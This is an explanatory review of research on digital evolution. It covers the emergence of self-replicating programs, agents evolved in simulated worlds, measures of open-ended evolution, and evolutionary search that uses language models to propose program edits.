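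One objection to this comparison is that random sampling replaces an entire program each time, whereas an interaction in the soup changes only about 1% to 2% of the bytes. Knierim and colleagues therefore also let programs mutate gradually without interacting. When each byte had a 1% chance of changing per step, a self-copying program appeared after an average of 440 million programs if all byte values were equally likely, 4.1 million if half the bytes were instructions, and 990,000 with the most successful distribution. The 4.1 million figure is slightly lower than the soup's, but halving the mutation rate raised it to 7.9 million, which is higher than the soup's. The most successful distribution needed fewer programs than the soup at every mutation rate tested.

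The comparison therefore depends heavily on the byte frequencies. It shows that interaction between programs isn't an unusually good search method, though not that random mutation is always better. An experimenter who knew only that the soup had undergone a dramatic transition could easily have concluded that interaction was unusually good.

### Appearance without takeover

Agüera y Arcas had explained the transition by symbiosis, in which simple replicators combine into a more capable one. In a run he describes in Nautilus, imperfect replicators began to overwrite one another after about 2 million interactions, and a program that copied its whole string suddenly emerged at about 5.6 million. (These figures come from a different dialect of BFF, so they can't be compared with the counts in the table.)

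*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Barricelli filled a row of 512 memory cells with numbers in 1953. Each number copied itself to another cell, at a distance given by its value, and groups of different numbers formed and reproduced together. Barricelli argued that reproduction and mutation could not by themselves explain how evolution begins, and that symbiosis was also needed. But his rules already made every number copy itself, so the experiment was about how replicators combine rather than how the first one arises.

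If replicators in BFF have to be assembled from smaller copied pieces, preventing this assembly should prevent replicators. Knierim and colleagues tested this by limiting what they call mergers, in which a program copies a run of neighbouring bytes that no program has copied together before. One limit was on a merger's depth, the number of earlier mergers its pieces had been through, and another was on its width, the number of separate pieces the copied string came from. If a merger exceeded the limit, the computer cancelled the interaction and returned both programs unchanged.

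With a limit as low as two, replicators still appeared, though somewhat later, but they did not take over. The strictest limit banned copying altogether, so programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one. Replicators then appeared much more slowly, but 40% of the runs had produced one after 50 million epochs. A replicator's first complete copy of itself probably brings together many bytes that have never moved together before. If so, a limit on width would cancel the step by which the replicator spreads.

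The first appearance of a replicator depends on how often the process happens to generate a working program, while its takeover depends on whether that program can spread. A program that copied itself at most of its opportunities could fill the soup within a few dozen of the 16,000 rounds, however long it took to arise. A dramatic transition is therefore not evidence that the process was a powerful search.

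These results are evidence against symbiosis being required for the first replicator, but they don't rule out a role for it later. Knierim and colleagues still think that living things make powerful use of recombination, the mixing of genetic material from different sources, but they don't consider interaction between BFF programs a good model of it.

### How common replicators are

The chance of a replicator appearing in random code depends on what share of all possible programs can copy themselves. For very short programs, researchers can measure this share by testing every one. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) ran all 209 billion possible Avida programs of eight instructions and found 914 replicators, or about one in 228 million. None of the 8 billion programs of seven instructions could copy itself.

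Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, argue that the chance of finding a replicator in random code depends on how much information it needs, not on its length, so longer replicators aren't necessarily rarer. Avida programs are built from 26 possible instructions, so if a replicator needs the equivalent of I instructions to be exactly right, the chance is about 26^(−I). The standard hand-written replicator is 15 instructions long. If it were the only replicator of that length, a thousand processors each testing a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it. But Adami and LaBar found 58 replicators among a billion random 15-instruction programs, which corresponds to an I of only about 5.1. At that rate, the same processors would find about 58 replicators every second.

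They then generated another billion programs in which each instruction was as common as it had been in those 58 replicators, and found 14,495 replicators. The effect resembles the one that Knierim and colleagues later found in BFF when half the bytes were made instructions. Unlike that change, this one depended on having already found replicators, because the instruction frequencies came from them.

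How easily replicators can be found also depends on the programming language. As Adami and LaBar point out, they would be very easy to find if a single instruction meant "copy the entire program". Avida has no such instruction, but it has separate ones for allocating memory, copying an instruction and splitting off the offspring, and all 914 of the shortest replicators use all three. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), John Koza found that random search could also produce self-copying programs in Lisp, an ordinary programming language.

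Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no transition in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to another place in the program if the result is zero or less. Self-copying programs are possible in SUBLEQ, so the ability to express a replicator doesn't guarantee that one will take over. Rarity is a plausible explanation, because each additional byte that must have one exact value makes a random program 256 times less likely to work. A replicator that needed only a few more such bytes than its BFF equivalent could be too rare to appear in any practical run. It is also possible that a replicator did appear but died out before spreading.

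### Which replicators last

The first replicator to appear may also be a poor starting point for further evolution. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015) studied 170 replicators from a search of 3 billion random Avida programs and found that most could evolve further but some could not.

C G and colleagues tested this on all 914 of the shortest replicators, which fall into two families that share different pairs of neighbouring instructions. They evolved ten populations from each replicator, rewarding the nine logic functions that Lenski and colleagues had used. Only one family evolved any of the functions. In a separate experiment, they put ten copies of every replicator into a single population, repeated this 200 times, and traced the most common program at the end of each run back to its ancestor among the replicators. These ancestors came mostly from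 a small group of similar programs, so which replicator took over was far from random.

A takeover is not always final, and it can reduce what a population can do. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with 2^19 random 32-byte programs in machine code for the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. They divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial to calculate. A program that got the right answer on three inputs was more likely to interact with another, but it still had to copy itself without help.

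The first replicators to dominate used a chain of instructions that each copied two bytes. The chain filled the entire program and left no room for calculation, so the number of polynomials solved fell as these replicators spread. They were later displaced by a type that used the Z80's built-in instruction for copying a block of memory. This type needed only a few bytes to copy itself, and the number of polynomials solved recovered and then grew. A test for replication alone would have shown success from the first takeover onwards, but would not have shown the loss and later gain in calculation.

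The compact replicators also survived mutation better. They eventually took over even when solving a polynomial brought no advantage, though more slowly. When Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copy instruction and its close relatives from the language, a third type of replicator emerged that copied one byte at a time in a loop. It took over consistently when solving polynomials helped a program to interact. Without that advantage, it had still not fully taken over after ten million epochs.

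## Sophisticated behaviour and lasting growth of complexity in simulated worlds

While a program can copy itself without sensing its surroundings, simulated animals have to find food and avoid danger in a world that changes as they eat, fight and die. Researchers often call the resulting behaviour sophisticated, but without a measure of sophistication, nobody can tell whether it appeared suddenly.

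### Tests of sophistication, and simple agents that pass them

One possible measure is the delay between an action and its payoff, but a long delay can occur without planning. An agent that always walks east and eats whatever it steps on would walk 50 squares inland to food if the food happened to lie in that direction, and it would seem to be planning ahead. Removing the food in full view of the agent would show that it wasn't, because it would keep walking.

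Memory use is another candidate. An agent that returns to water after a long trip may be remembering the way, but it could also do this without memory if it had a compass and could sense how much water it was carrying. It would walk east while it had plenty and west when it was running low. In a stricter test, the experimenter shows the agent a cue, removes it, and later offers a choice where the right option depends on the cue. What the agent can sense when it chooses is kept the same whichever cue it saw.

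Success in unfamiliar environments can also mislead. An agent that always follows the wall on its left will get out of many mazes it has never seen. A new maze is informative only if this rule fails there, for example because the goal is in the middle and the walls around it don't connect to the outer wall.

Experimenters can also remove a sense or a memory and measure how much performance drops, but performance can drop even if the agent was not using the information. For example, an agent in an evenly lit world might have a network that needs some signal from the eye to produce any movement. Blinding this agent would stop it moving, even if it had never used its eye to find anything. A better method is to replay signals that the eye recorded at another time. These have the usual brightness but no connection to what is in front of the agent, so only an agent that uses what it sees will do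 worse. The same method works for memory.

### Agents that learned to mine a beach

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues evolved neural-network agents through survival and reproduction alone, without scoring or training them. Agents had to collect water, energy and biomass (the material their bodies were made of), and an agent that collected enough could produce a copy of itself with small random changes to all its weights. Each agent had its own network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters and no memory. The study, led by Aaron Walsman of Harvard's Kempner Institute, used grids of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares and populations of over 60,000.

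In one world, a beach bordered the water. In a typical run with agents that could sense only their own condition and the square they stood on, those that wandered ashore could not find their way back. They died and left their biomass on land. The total biomass was fixed, so less and less remained in the water, and the population died out after about 185,000 steps.

When the agents also had a compass, the population at first declined in the same way. After about 150,000 steps, some agents began to walk inland, eat and return to the water, a behaviour the researchers call mining. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population stayed largely stable for the remaining 1.8 million steps. The early deaths made this change more dramatic, because every agent that died ashore added to the food available to the first lineage that could collect it.

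Mining involves a long delay between action and benefit, but these agents had no memory, and the water-level rule described above would be enough to produce mining. Results from other landscapes suggest that the agents did rely on a simple rule. Populations with a compass developed mining in all eight runs on an island and an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads back to water. They did so in five of eight runs around a lake and a channel, where no such rule works.

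The researchers counted a run as mining if the biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak. Three of four island populations without a compass also met this criterion, although their biomass fell by only 31% to 47%, compared with about 95% for populations with a compass. Agents can therefore pass the test without a sense of direction, probably because on an island they can get back to the water by chance.

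### Does world size act as a control parameter?

Bejjani and colleagues ran the beach world four times at each of five sizes, with a starting population proportional to the area. The table shows the runs with a compass.

| Squares per side | Runs with mining | Populations that died out | Average size of first drop in biomass on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 82% |
| 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 58% |
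| 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 45% |
| 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 20% |
| 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 14% |

Without a compass, mining appeared in only one of 20 runs, and every population outside the largest world died out.

Mining looks more reliable in larger worlds, but this depends on the 10% threshold. With a 20% threshold for the first drop, no run in the largest world would have counted, and only one of the four runs at 512 squares would have. In a large world, the middle of the beach is far from the water, so the agents may have cleared only a strip along the shore.

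A larger set of 192 runs compared worlds of 128 and 512 squares per side. Mining arose at about six times the rate in the larger world, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 10, and populations died out at about one twenty-fifth the rate. These two results are connected, because a population that has died out can't discover mining. In the runs summarised in the table, mining didn't begin earlier in larger worlds. It began after an average of 56,000 steps in the largest worlds and 40,000 in the smallest, with no clear trend in between.

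Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world behaves like many small ones side by side. They compared four runs in worlds 512 squares wide with 16 runs at 256 and 64 at 128, which kept the total area the same. Mining appeared in every run at the largest of these sizes, commonly at the middle size and unreliably at the smallest. They concluded that large worlds have different dynamics and don't merely average over more area.

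This conclusion is too strong. If half of all small worlds died out, a group of 16 independent ones would all die out only once in 65,536 attempts. Joining them would therefore make extinction very rare even if nothing changed inside each one, and survivors could repopulate the empty areas. A fairer comparison would divide the 64 small runs into four groups of 16 and count how many groups contained at least one success.

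Other experiments in the study suggest that size mainly makes success more reliable. At a fixed world size, starting with 128 agents worked as well as starting with 8,192, because the population soon settled at whatever number the food could support. Adding biomass supported more agents and made mining more common. In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, John (2026) reports Walsman's explanation that a larger population is less likely to be wiped out by an early accident and has more time to recover.

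The best evidence for a stronger effect comes from agents with very small networks. All four populations of these agents died out at 256 squares, but populations at 512 consistently developed mining. With so few runs, the chance of success could still be rising gradually. The mutation rate is a more promising control parameter, since populations died out when it was very low or very high and usually developed mining in between.

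### How sight changed foraging and fighting

In an ocean world, Bejjani and colleagues compared agents that could see the 7-by-7 area around them with blind ones. Sighted agents moved less, ate more often and supported larger populations. In a world 128 squares per side, living agents contained 41% of all biomass if they could see and 35% if they were blind. In a world 1,024 squares per side, the figures were 37% and 15%.

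The advantage of sight therefore grew with world size, but only because blind agents did worse. These agents often gathered in the corners, and a larger world has more open water per corner. Someone who saw only the gap between the two groups could easily conclude that larger worlds had produced better vision.

The number of kills per attack is an even less reliable measure of skill. An attack killed every agent in a 3-by-3 area, and blind agents sometimes formed dense clusters, where even a random attack would hit another agent. One blind population at 256 squares averaged 1.07 kills per attack, compared with about 0.75 for sighted agents.

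### Evolving eyes

*What if eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025) combined evolution with learning. An agent's genotype described its eyes and the size of its neural network. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which adjusts behaviour according to rewards, trained the network from scratch. The agent's fitness was its average reward after training. Offspring inherited the design of the eyes but none of the learned behaviour.

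All populations started with a single eye containing one light sensor. After 50 generations of navigating a maze, agents typically had seven eyes spread around the body, each with four sensors. Agents that had to tell food from similar-looking poison evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 sensors each. The researchers ran each task five times with different random seeds, so the results are good evidence that the task shaped the eyes. However, each population faced only one task, whereas animals face many at once.

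In another experiment, only the size of the pupil could evolve at first. Smaller pupils gave sharper images but let in less light, so performance levelled off once the eyes resembled pinhole cameras. At generation 30, the researchers also let the material in front of the pupil evolve. Performance dipped as random shapes scattered the light, then improved as the shapes became lenses. By generation 130, agents could find food reliably.

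The plateau ended because the researchers added new genes. No mutation could have produced a lens before generation 30, even though the plateau looks like an epoch that ended in an innovation. Experimenters who expand what can evolve partway through a run should mark on the plot when they did so, because otherwise readers may think the population discovered the improvement unaided.

Tiwary and colleagues also varied eyesight, network size and memory directly. A larger network improved performance only if the eyes were sharp enough to supply useful detail. Access to more past images partly made up for a smaller network, especially when the agent had to track moving objects. The drop in performance from removing an agent's memory therefore depends on the rest of its design.

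OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment (2019) is a well-known earlier example of behaviour that developed in stages. Hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and hiders then learned to put the ramps out of reach. The experiment shows that competition can lead to a series of new tactics. The agents learned these tactics through reinforcement learning, without inheritance or selection among offspring, so the experiment isn't evidence about evolution.

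### What counts as open-ended evolution?

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new adaptive forms without settling into a stable state. Some researchers consider continual novelty sufficient for evolution to count as open-ended, while others also require that complexity can grow without a preset limit (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*).

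Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, describe two attempts to classify the possibilities. A workshop in York separated the continuing production of adaptive novelty from the continuing growth of complexity, either in individuals or in their interactions. It counted major transitions and improvements in the ability to evolve as forms of novelty. A later list, named after a workshop in Tokyo, has four categories:

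- interesting new kinds of entities and interactions
- improvements in the ability to evolve
- major transitions
- changes in meaning, such as shifts in how people use tags on web services

Packard and colleagues call the list provisional and say they reached no consensus. They also admit that "interesting" is vague and subjective. But a condition like this is necessary, because endless novelty can be trivial. They cite a system by Arend Hintze that never stops producing new entities, although the entities are statistically very similar. A program that printed random numbers would have the same problem.

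Novelty is also hard to measure, because researchers can gather statistics only on kinds of things they have specified, and open-ended evolution is supposed to produce kinds that nobody specified. They often deal with this by defining an enormous space of possibilities and starting the population in a small corner of it. Evolution can then look open-ended until it runs out of space. Packard and colleagues describe an alternative used on patents, in which a learning algorithm looks for new clusters of technology as the data arrive.

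### Evolutionary activity and its neutral control

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard's evolutionary activity statistics measure whether new components persist for longer than chance would explain. A component can be a gene, a whole genotype or anything else that offspring inherit. In the simplest version, each component has a counter that rises by one in every generation in which the component is present. If *a*ᵢ is the counter of component *i* and *D* is the number of different components present, the mean activity is

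(Σ *a*ᵢ) / *D*.

Useful components tend to last, but harmless ones can also last by luck. The researchers therefore run a neutral control, a second population with the same mutation rate and numbers of births and deaths, but where the individuals that reproduce or die are chosen at random. If components in the control almost never reach a count of 200, a component in the real population that passes 200 has probably helped its carriers. New activity is the sum of the counters of components that have just crossed this threshold, divided by *D*. For evolution to count as unbounded, new activity must continue while diversity or mean activity keeps growing.

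Mean activity alone can't show whether a population is still evolving. If every individual keeps the same genotype for a million generations, that genotype's counter reaches a million and mean activity rises throughout. New activity stays at zero, which shows that evolution has stopped.

Measurements of new activity can also wrongly include a useless gene. If it is in the same genotype as a very useful one, and reproduction doesn't separate them, both will persist and cross the threshold. The neutral control can't correct for this, because it contains no useful genes for useless ones to persist alongside.

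The choice of components matters even more. If an experimenter counts only Avida's nine logic functions, there can be at most nine new components, no matter what else the programs evolve. If the experimenter counts whole genotypes instead, they may change so often that none persists. López-Díaz and colleagues object that researchers must choose the components beforehand, and that a component may take on a new function during the run while its counter simply keeps rising.

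### The MODES toolbox

The MODES toolbox, which Emily Dolson and colleagues published in 2019, starts by removing variants that are likely to be short-lived. At each checkpoint, it looks back a fixed number of generations and keeps only individuals whose descendants are still alive. It also ignores parts of the genotype that make no difference to fitness, so two genotypes that differ only in idle instructions count as one type. It then calculates four quantities:

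- Change is the number of surviving types that were absent at the previous checkpoint.
- Novelty is the number that were absent at every earlier checkpoint.
- Complexity is the number of sites that matter in the most complex surviving type.
- Ecology is the Shannon entropy of the types, which is higher when many types are about equally common.

In the hypothetical run below, 12 sites matter in type A, 15 in B and 14 in C.

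| Checkpoint | Surviving types | Change | Novelty | Complexity | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | – | 12 | 0 bits |
| 2 | Half A, half B | 1 | 1 | 15 | 1 bit |
| 3 | Half A, half C | 1 | 1 | 14 | 1 bit |
| 4 | Half A, half B | 1 | 0 | 15 | 1 bit |

Type B returns at the fourth checkpoint, which counts as change but not as novelty. A population that cycled between B and C forever would keep scoring for change but never for novelty.

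The other measures have weaknesses too. Novelty can remain high if there are many trivially different ways to do the same thing, and the ecology measure doesn't distinguish types that depend on one another from types that merely live side by side. Some lineages survive by luck even without selection, so passing the filter doesn't prove that a lineage is well adapted. Running MODES on a null model without selection would show how high the scores can get by chance. López-Díaz and colleagues add that some of the measures make sense only in Avida, because other systems may have no obvious equivalent of a site that matters.

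### Tierra and Avida level off

In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish tested whether Tierra's programs became more complex over a run of 6 billion executed instructions. He gave programs processor time in proportion to their length so that long programs were not at a disadvantage. The maximum program length rose from 80 instructions to 526 within the first 1.4 billion executed instructions.

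He measured complexity by how many genotypes produce the same behaviour. With Tierra's 32 instructions, the complexity of a program of length ℓ is

ℓ − log₃₂ (number of programs of that length that behave identically).

If 32²⁰ variants of an 80-instruction program all behave the same way, the program has the equivalent of 20 instructions that can vary freely, and a complexity of 60. Standish pitted programs from the run against each other in pairs and grouped those that behaved identically, which left 26 distinct types. He then estimated the complexity of each type by sampling its mutants.

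The program that started the run had a complexity of about 70. The nine types that first appeared after 2.4 billion instructions had complexities between 26 and 44, and one of them, with 397 instructions, had a complexity of only 34. Measuring length would have shown substantial growth, even though the amount of code that mattered had fallen. Standish points out that this was a single run, and not an especially long one. His tests also involved only two programs at a time, so they could miss abilities that require larger groups.

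Guttenberg and Goldenfeld (2007) report in *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* that program length in Tierra grew in bursts separated by longer and longer stalls. In Avida, complexity in a single niche rises and then levels off at the amount of information the niche can supply. This is expected under Avida's usual rewards, because a program that already performs all nine rewarded logic functions gains nothing by performing a tenth.

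POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, 2019) generates new environments to avoid running out of challenges. It pairs simulated walkers with obstacle courses, makes altered copies of the courses, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard. It also tries walkers from one course on others, since an ability gained on one may help on another. The original version described each course with a few numbers, such as gap width and stump height, so it could combine obstacles and make them harder but could not invent new kinds.

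Geb, a world of competing agents created by Alastair Channon, has a better claim to open-endedness. Its evolution is classified as unbounded based on activity statistics. Channon also found that maximum individual complexity kept rising as he enlarged both the world and the maximum size of the agents' networks. But Packard and colleagues report that this growth was only logarithmic, meaning each tenfold enlargement adds the same amount of complexity. Further gains can therefore require extremely large amounts of computation, even if growth has no limit.

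### Hash Chemistry

Hash Chemistry is a family of models designed so that evolution never runs out of larger structures to try. The models score structures with a hash function, which turns any input into a repeatable but practically random number. In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) review the models and report new experiments with the version that places structures on a grid.

In this version, each occupied square has one of 1,000 types, and connected squares form a structure. The computer picks two occupied squares at random, scores the structures they belong to, and copies the higher-scoring structure over the other, with some errors. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of the 1,000 possible single squares will score about 0.999. There are at least a million possible pairs, so the best pair will probably score about 0.999999. Once a population has found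 the best single square, it can improve only by forming larger structures, and the same is true at every later size. This creates a built-in pressure towards larger structures, but doesn't guarantee that they will form.

On grids up to 300 squares wide, typical structures stayed at two or three squares. In longer runs on a grid 200 squares wide, the number of different patterns kept rising with no clear limit. Evolution there was open-ended if that requires only continuing novelty, but not if it also requires growing complexity.

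On grids between 320 and 400 squares wide, average size jumped into the thousands in 50% to 70% of the ten runs at each width. Runs at widths from 300 to 320 showed no sharp threshold. The jump occurred in three of ten runs at 302 squares and in none at 316. Horiguchi and Sayama compare the jump to nucleation, in which a rare seed forms by chance and then grows rapidly, as when water freezes, but say it isn't a phase transition in the strict sense.

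The jump comes from how the computer picks competitors. A structure that covers *s* of the *N* occupied squares has a chance of

1 − (1 − *s*/*N*)²

of taking part in a competition, or about 2*s*/*N* when it is small. A structure ten times as large therefore competes about ten times as often and has more chances to be copied. Once one structure gets far enough ahead, it takes over, and its score hardly matters. Average size and average score even moved in opposite directions on the larger grids.

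This mechanism doesn't explain why grid size matters, so Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges of the grid. In the original version, the computer cut off any part of a copy that extended beyond the edge. With no edges, the jump occurred in 29 of 30 runs, at widths from 200 to 360 squares. World size had acted as a control parameter only because growing structures were more likely to be cut off in small worlds. Joining the edges of Bejjani and colleagues' ocean world would help show whether corners caused blind agents to perform poorly in larger worlds.

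After the jump, the largest structure filled about 65% of the grid, whatever the grid's width, so the available space limited its size. Size is also a poor measure of complexity here, as Horiguchi and Sayama acknowledge, because a huge structure may not do anything that a small one can't.

### Driven and passive growth

Complexity can also grow even when being complex gives no advantage. In a simple model, 1,000 lineages start at the lowest possible complexity. In each generation, each lineage is equally likely to gain or lose one unit, but none can fall below the minimum. After 100 generations, the average is about 8 units above the minimum. After 10,000, the average is about 80 units above it, and the most complex lineage is about 340 above.

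This is passive growth, in which lineages spread upwards because their complexity cannot fall below a minimum. The average keeps rising without limit, though each doubling takes four times as long as the one before. In a driven trend, by contrast, increases are more common than decreases even in lineages far above the minimum, for example because selection favours complexity.

Passive growth would satisfy a definition that requires only that complexity keep increasing. To tell passive growth from driven growth, an experimenter can follow lineages that are already well above the minimum complexity and count how often they gain and lose complexity. If growth is passive, some individuals will also stay near the minimum, whereas a strong drive will usually raise the complexity of even the simplest. The most direct check is to remove the suspected cause, as Zaman and colleagues did when they ran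 Avida without parasites.

In Guttenberg and Goldenfeld's model, organisms always gain an advantage by becoming more complex than their rivals. Each organism has a string of 2,048 letters, some of which form weapons or defences. A predator can eat its neighbour if it has a sequence of weapon letters that the neighbour's defences don't match, and a longer weapon can always overcome a shorter defence.

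Complexity, measured by the longest working sequence, still levelled off. At ten letters, random mutations are 60 times as likely to shorten the sequence as to extend it. This imbalance worsens as the sequence grows, while the advantage of one more letter stays the same. Duplicating whole stretches of code sped up growth because it could copy a long sequence without breaking it, but growth still stopped at a level that depended on the mutation rate and the number of organisms.

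Guttenberg and Goldenfeld argue that complexity could keep rising if this limit were removed, but their finite simulations can't demonstrate it. The simulations do provide a useful baseline from small worlds with high mutation rates. Defences there reached about 6.65 letters, roughly the length expected in a random string with the same proportion of defence letters. Selection had made those letters more common but hadn't arranged them into longer sequences.

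### Jumps that stop, and growth without jumps

A jump doesn't imply that growth will continue. Mining transformed the beach world within about 50,000 steps, after which the population remained largely stable. The giant structures in Hash Chemistry stopped growing once they filled most of the grid. Both exploited something limited, and using it up removed the reason for further growth.

Continued growth doesn't require a jump either. The randomly changing lineages never gained more than one unit of complexity at a time, yet their average complexity would rise forever. A driven trend can be just as smooth if small improvements are always available.

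A jump may make later growth in complexity more likely if it creates new ways of being fit, as the first parasites in Tierra did by making resistance useful. Whether growth continues depends on what the new situation rewards and how much room it leaves for further growth. Measuring the jump doesn't show either of these, so a forecast of later growth has to use data from after the jump.

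## Evolution with language models as the source of variation

Random mutations don't depend on what a program does. A language model reads the program before changing it, so it can make purposeful edits that alter many parts at once. Suppose a program improves only if three particular instructions change together. At the mutation rate that Lenski and colleagues used in Avida, a copy has roughly a one in a trillion chance of getting all three changes. A language model that recognises how the instructions fit together might make all three changes in a single edit once in fifty attempts.

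Using a language model to propose changes could make progress smoother, if the model finds small improvements so often that the population never stalls, or more abrupt, if single edits bring large gains. The model may also never propose a program that looks unlike the code it was trained on, whereas random mutation gives every change some probability, however small.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

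Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) both evolve programs in this way. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), an AlphaEvolve user first supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent, and usually some other programs, from an archive of earlier programs and their scores.
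2. It writes a prompt. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) lists the contents as a description of the task, the chosen programs, their scores and rules for replacing code.
3. A language model proposes an edit to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) adds that each evaluation has a fixed time limit.
5. The best working programs enter the archive, where they can become parents in later cycles.

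Offspring inherit their parents' code because the prompt contains it. To keep the archive varied, AlphaEvolve can divide it into islands, which are populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. It can also use MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if one scores higher than the other.

*PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists the successive gains that a similar system made on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Earlier contributors had cut the training time from about 2,700 seconds to 142 over 40 versions.

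| Change | Training time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 142.8 s | – |
| Loading data in advance and dividing it among the processors | 141.9 s | 0.9 s |
| New initial values for connections that skip layers | 141.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Several adjusted numerical settings | 140.8 s | 0.7 s |
| New schedule for how much text the model reads at once | 140.2 s | 0.6 s |

No single gain stands out, and together they save 1.8%. The list doesn't include how many proposals it took to reach each gain, so the run could still have stalled for long periods between gains.

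### Frequent small improvements

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks. The models had to find short routes between cities, improve prompts, fit equations to data and write rules for packing items into bins. Each run lasted 30 generations, usually with ten proposals per generation. On each task, all models started with the same initial population, and parents always came from the best 20% of the current population.

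The researchers call it a breakthrough when a generation produces a better solution than any earlier generation. The breakthrough rate is the fraction of a run's generations that produce one, so a run with nine breakthroughs in 30 generations would have a rate of 0.3. This rate explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as the models' ability to solve the tasks without evolution. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for example, averaged 42.8 out of 100 without evolution, compared with 53.3 for GPT-4o. After evolution, it averaged 81.6 and GPT-4o averaged 77.4.

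Novelty, measured by how much a solution differed from all earlier ones, did not predict final scores. It raised the chance of a breakthrough only when the population's solutions stayed similar to one another. The best runs made frequent small improvements to good solutions, while weaker runs moved between very different solutions and stagnated after occasional breakthroughs.

Breakthrough rate and final score are linked partly by definition. All models start a task from the same best score, so a run's final score is that starting score plus the sum of its breakthroughs. A run with more breakthroughs will end higher unless they are smaller. An experiment with mixed models gives some independent support for the link. Zhang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the proposals with those of a model that had similar initial ability but improved on parent solutions less often. As that share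 grew, final scores fell steadily for city routes and bin packing, and less consistently for prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the replacement model may have differed in other ways too.

These results are evidence against expecting long plateaus and rare leaps in short runs with a capable model. Most breakthroughs came early, so a long plateau more likely means that the model has run out of useful edits than that a leap is coming. The shape of the curve doesn't help distinguish the two, because a plot of the best score so far is always a staircase that stays flat until a new score beats the best one.

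The evidence is weaker for longer runs. A leap with a 1 in 10,000 chance per proposal would occur in only about 3% of runs with 300 proposals. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) sampled up to 22,400 programs per run with FunSearch, and the same leap would have an 89% chance of occurring in a run of that length if the odds stayed constant. Zhang and colleagues also used models that were old by 2026, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer ones may make larger useful edits.

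### Edits that return to familiar programs

*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) examines how a language model varies programs when there is no selection. The researchers asked a model to mutate a program written in a small language for steering an agent around a grid, accepted any valid result, and repeated this 300 times to form a chain. They counted how many different programs appeared in each chain, and how many different skeletons, where a skeleton is a program's structure with the specific actions, directions and conditions left blank.

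| Source of mutations | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | About 270 | About 143 |
| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model asked for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |

The rows for the model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, are averages over 30 chains. In a wider test of 50 prompts, 87% of chains visited fewer than 20 skeletons. Some chains ended up alternating between the same two programs. Asking for small changes doesn't fully explain this, because small changes can add up to large ones if the model doesn't keep undoing them.

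The narrowing isn't inevitable either. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning visited up to 225 skeletons, more than random mutation did, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes visited only one. Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain per model on each of four prompts, so the ranking of models is uncertain. They also didn't test what the programs did, and two programs with the same skeleton can behave very differently.

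If the same thing happens during evolution, it will change how populations escape from stalls. Under random mutation, a population can drift across a neutral set of equally good programs until it finds a portal. A model that keeps returning to the same ten structures can't search the set this way, even with more time. Language models may therefore make it easier to cross a valley of worse programs but harder to find a rare portal in a neutral set. Selection might push a population beyond the familiar structures, but Gurkan and colleagues left open whether it does.

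### Why runs stall

Yan and colleagues found stalls in full evolutionary runs with selection. They gave several systems 1,000 iterations to recover an equation of motion from data, and repeated each experiment ten times. The worst run of OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, had about 1,200 times the error of its best run. Runs that didn't find a good equation early rarely found one later.

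The researchers attribute the link between early and later failure to the prompt. Most proposals fail, so the history in the prompt fills up with failed attempts, and the model keeps suggesting variations on them. If they are right, the chance of an innovation falls during a stall, whereas van Nimwegen and Crutchfield could treat it as constant. But early failure would also predict later failure if some runs started in worse places.

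A stepwise comparison gives better evidence for their explanation. When Yan and colleagues removed unpromising ideas from the history, the average and best results improved, but the worst runs still stalled. They then added backtracking, which returns a stalled run to an earlier state and deletes what came after. This eliminated the worst results but slightly harmed the best ones. To detect a stall, the system calculates how much of the remaining gap each new best result closes:

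relative progress = (previous best − new best) / (previous best − target).

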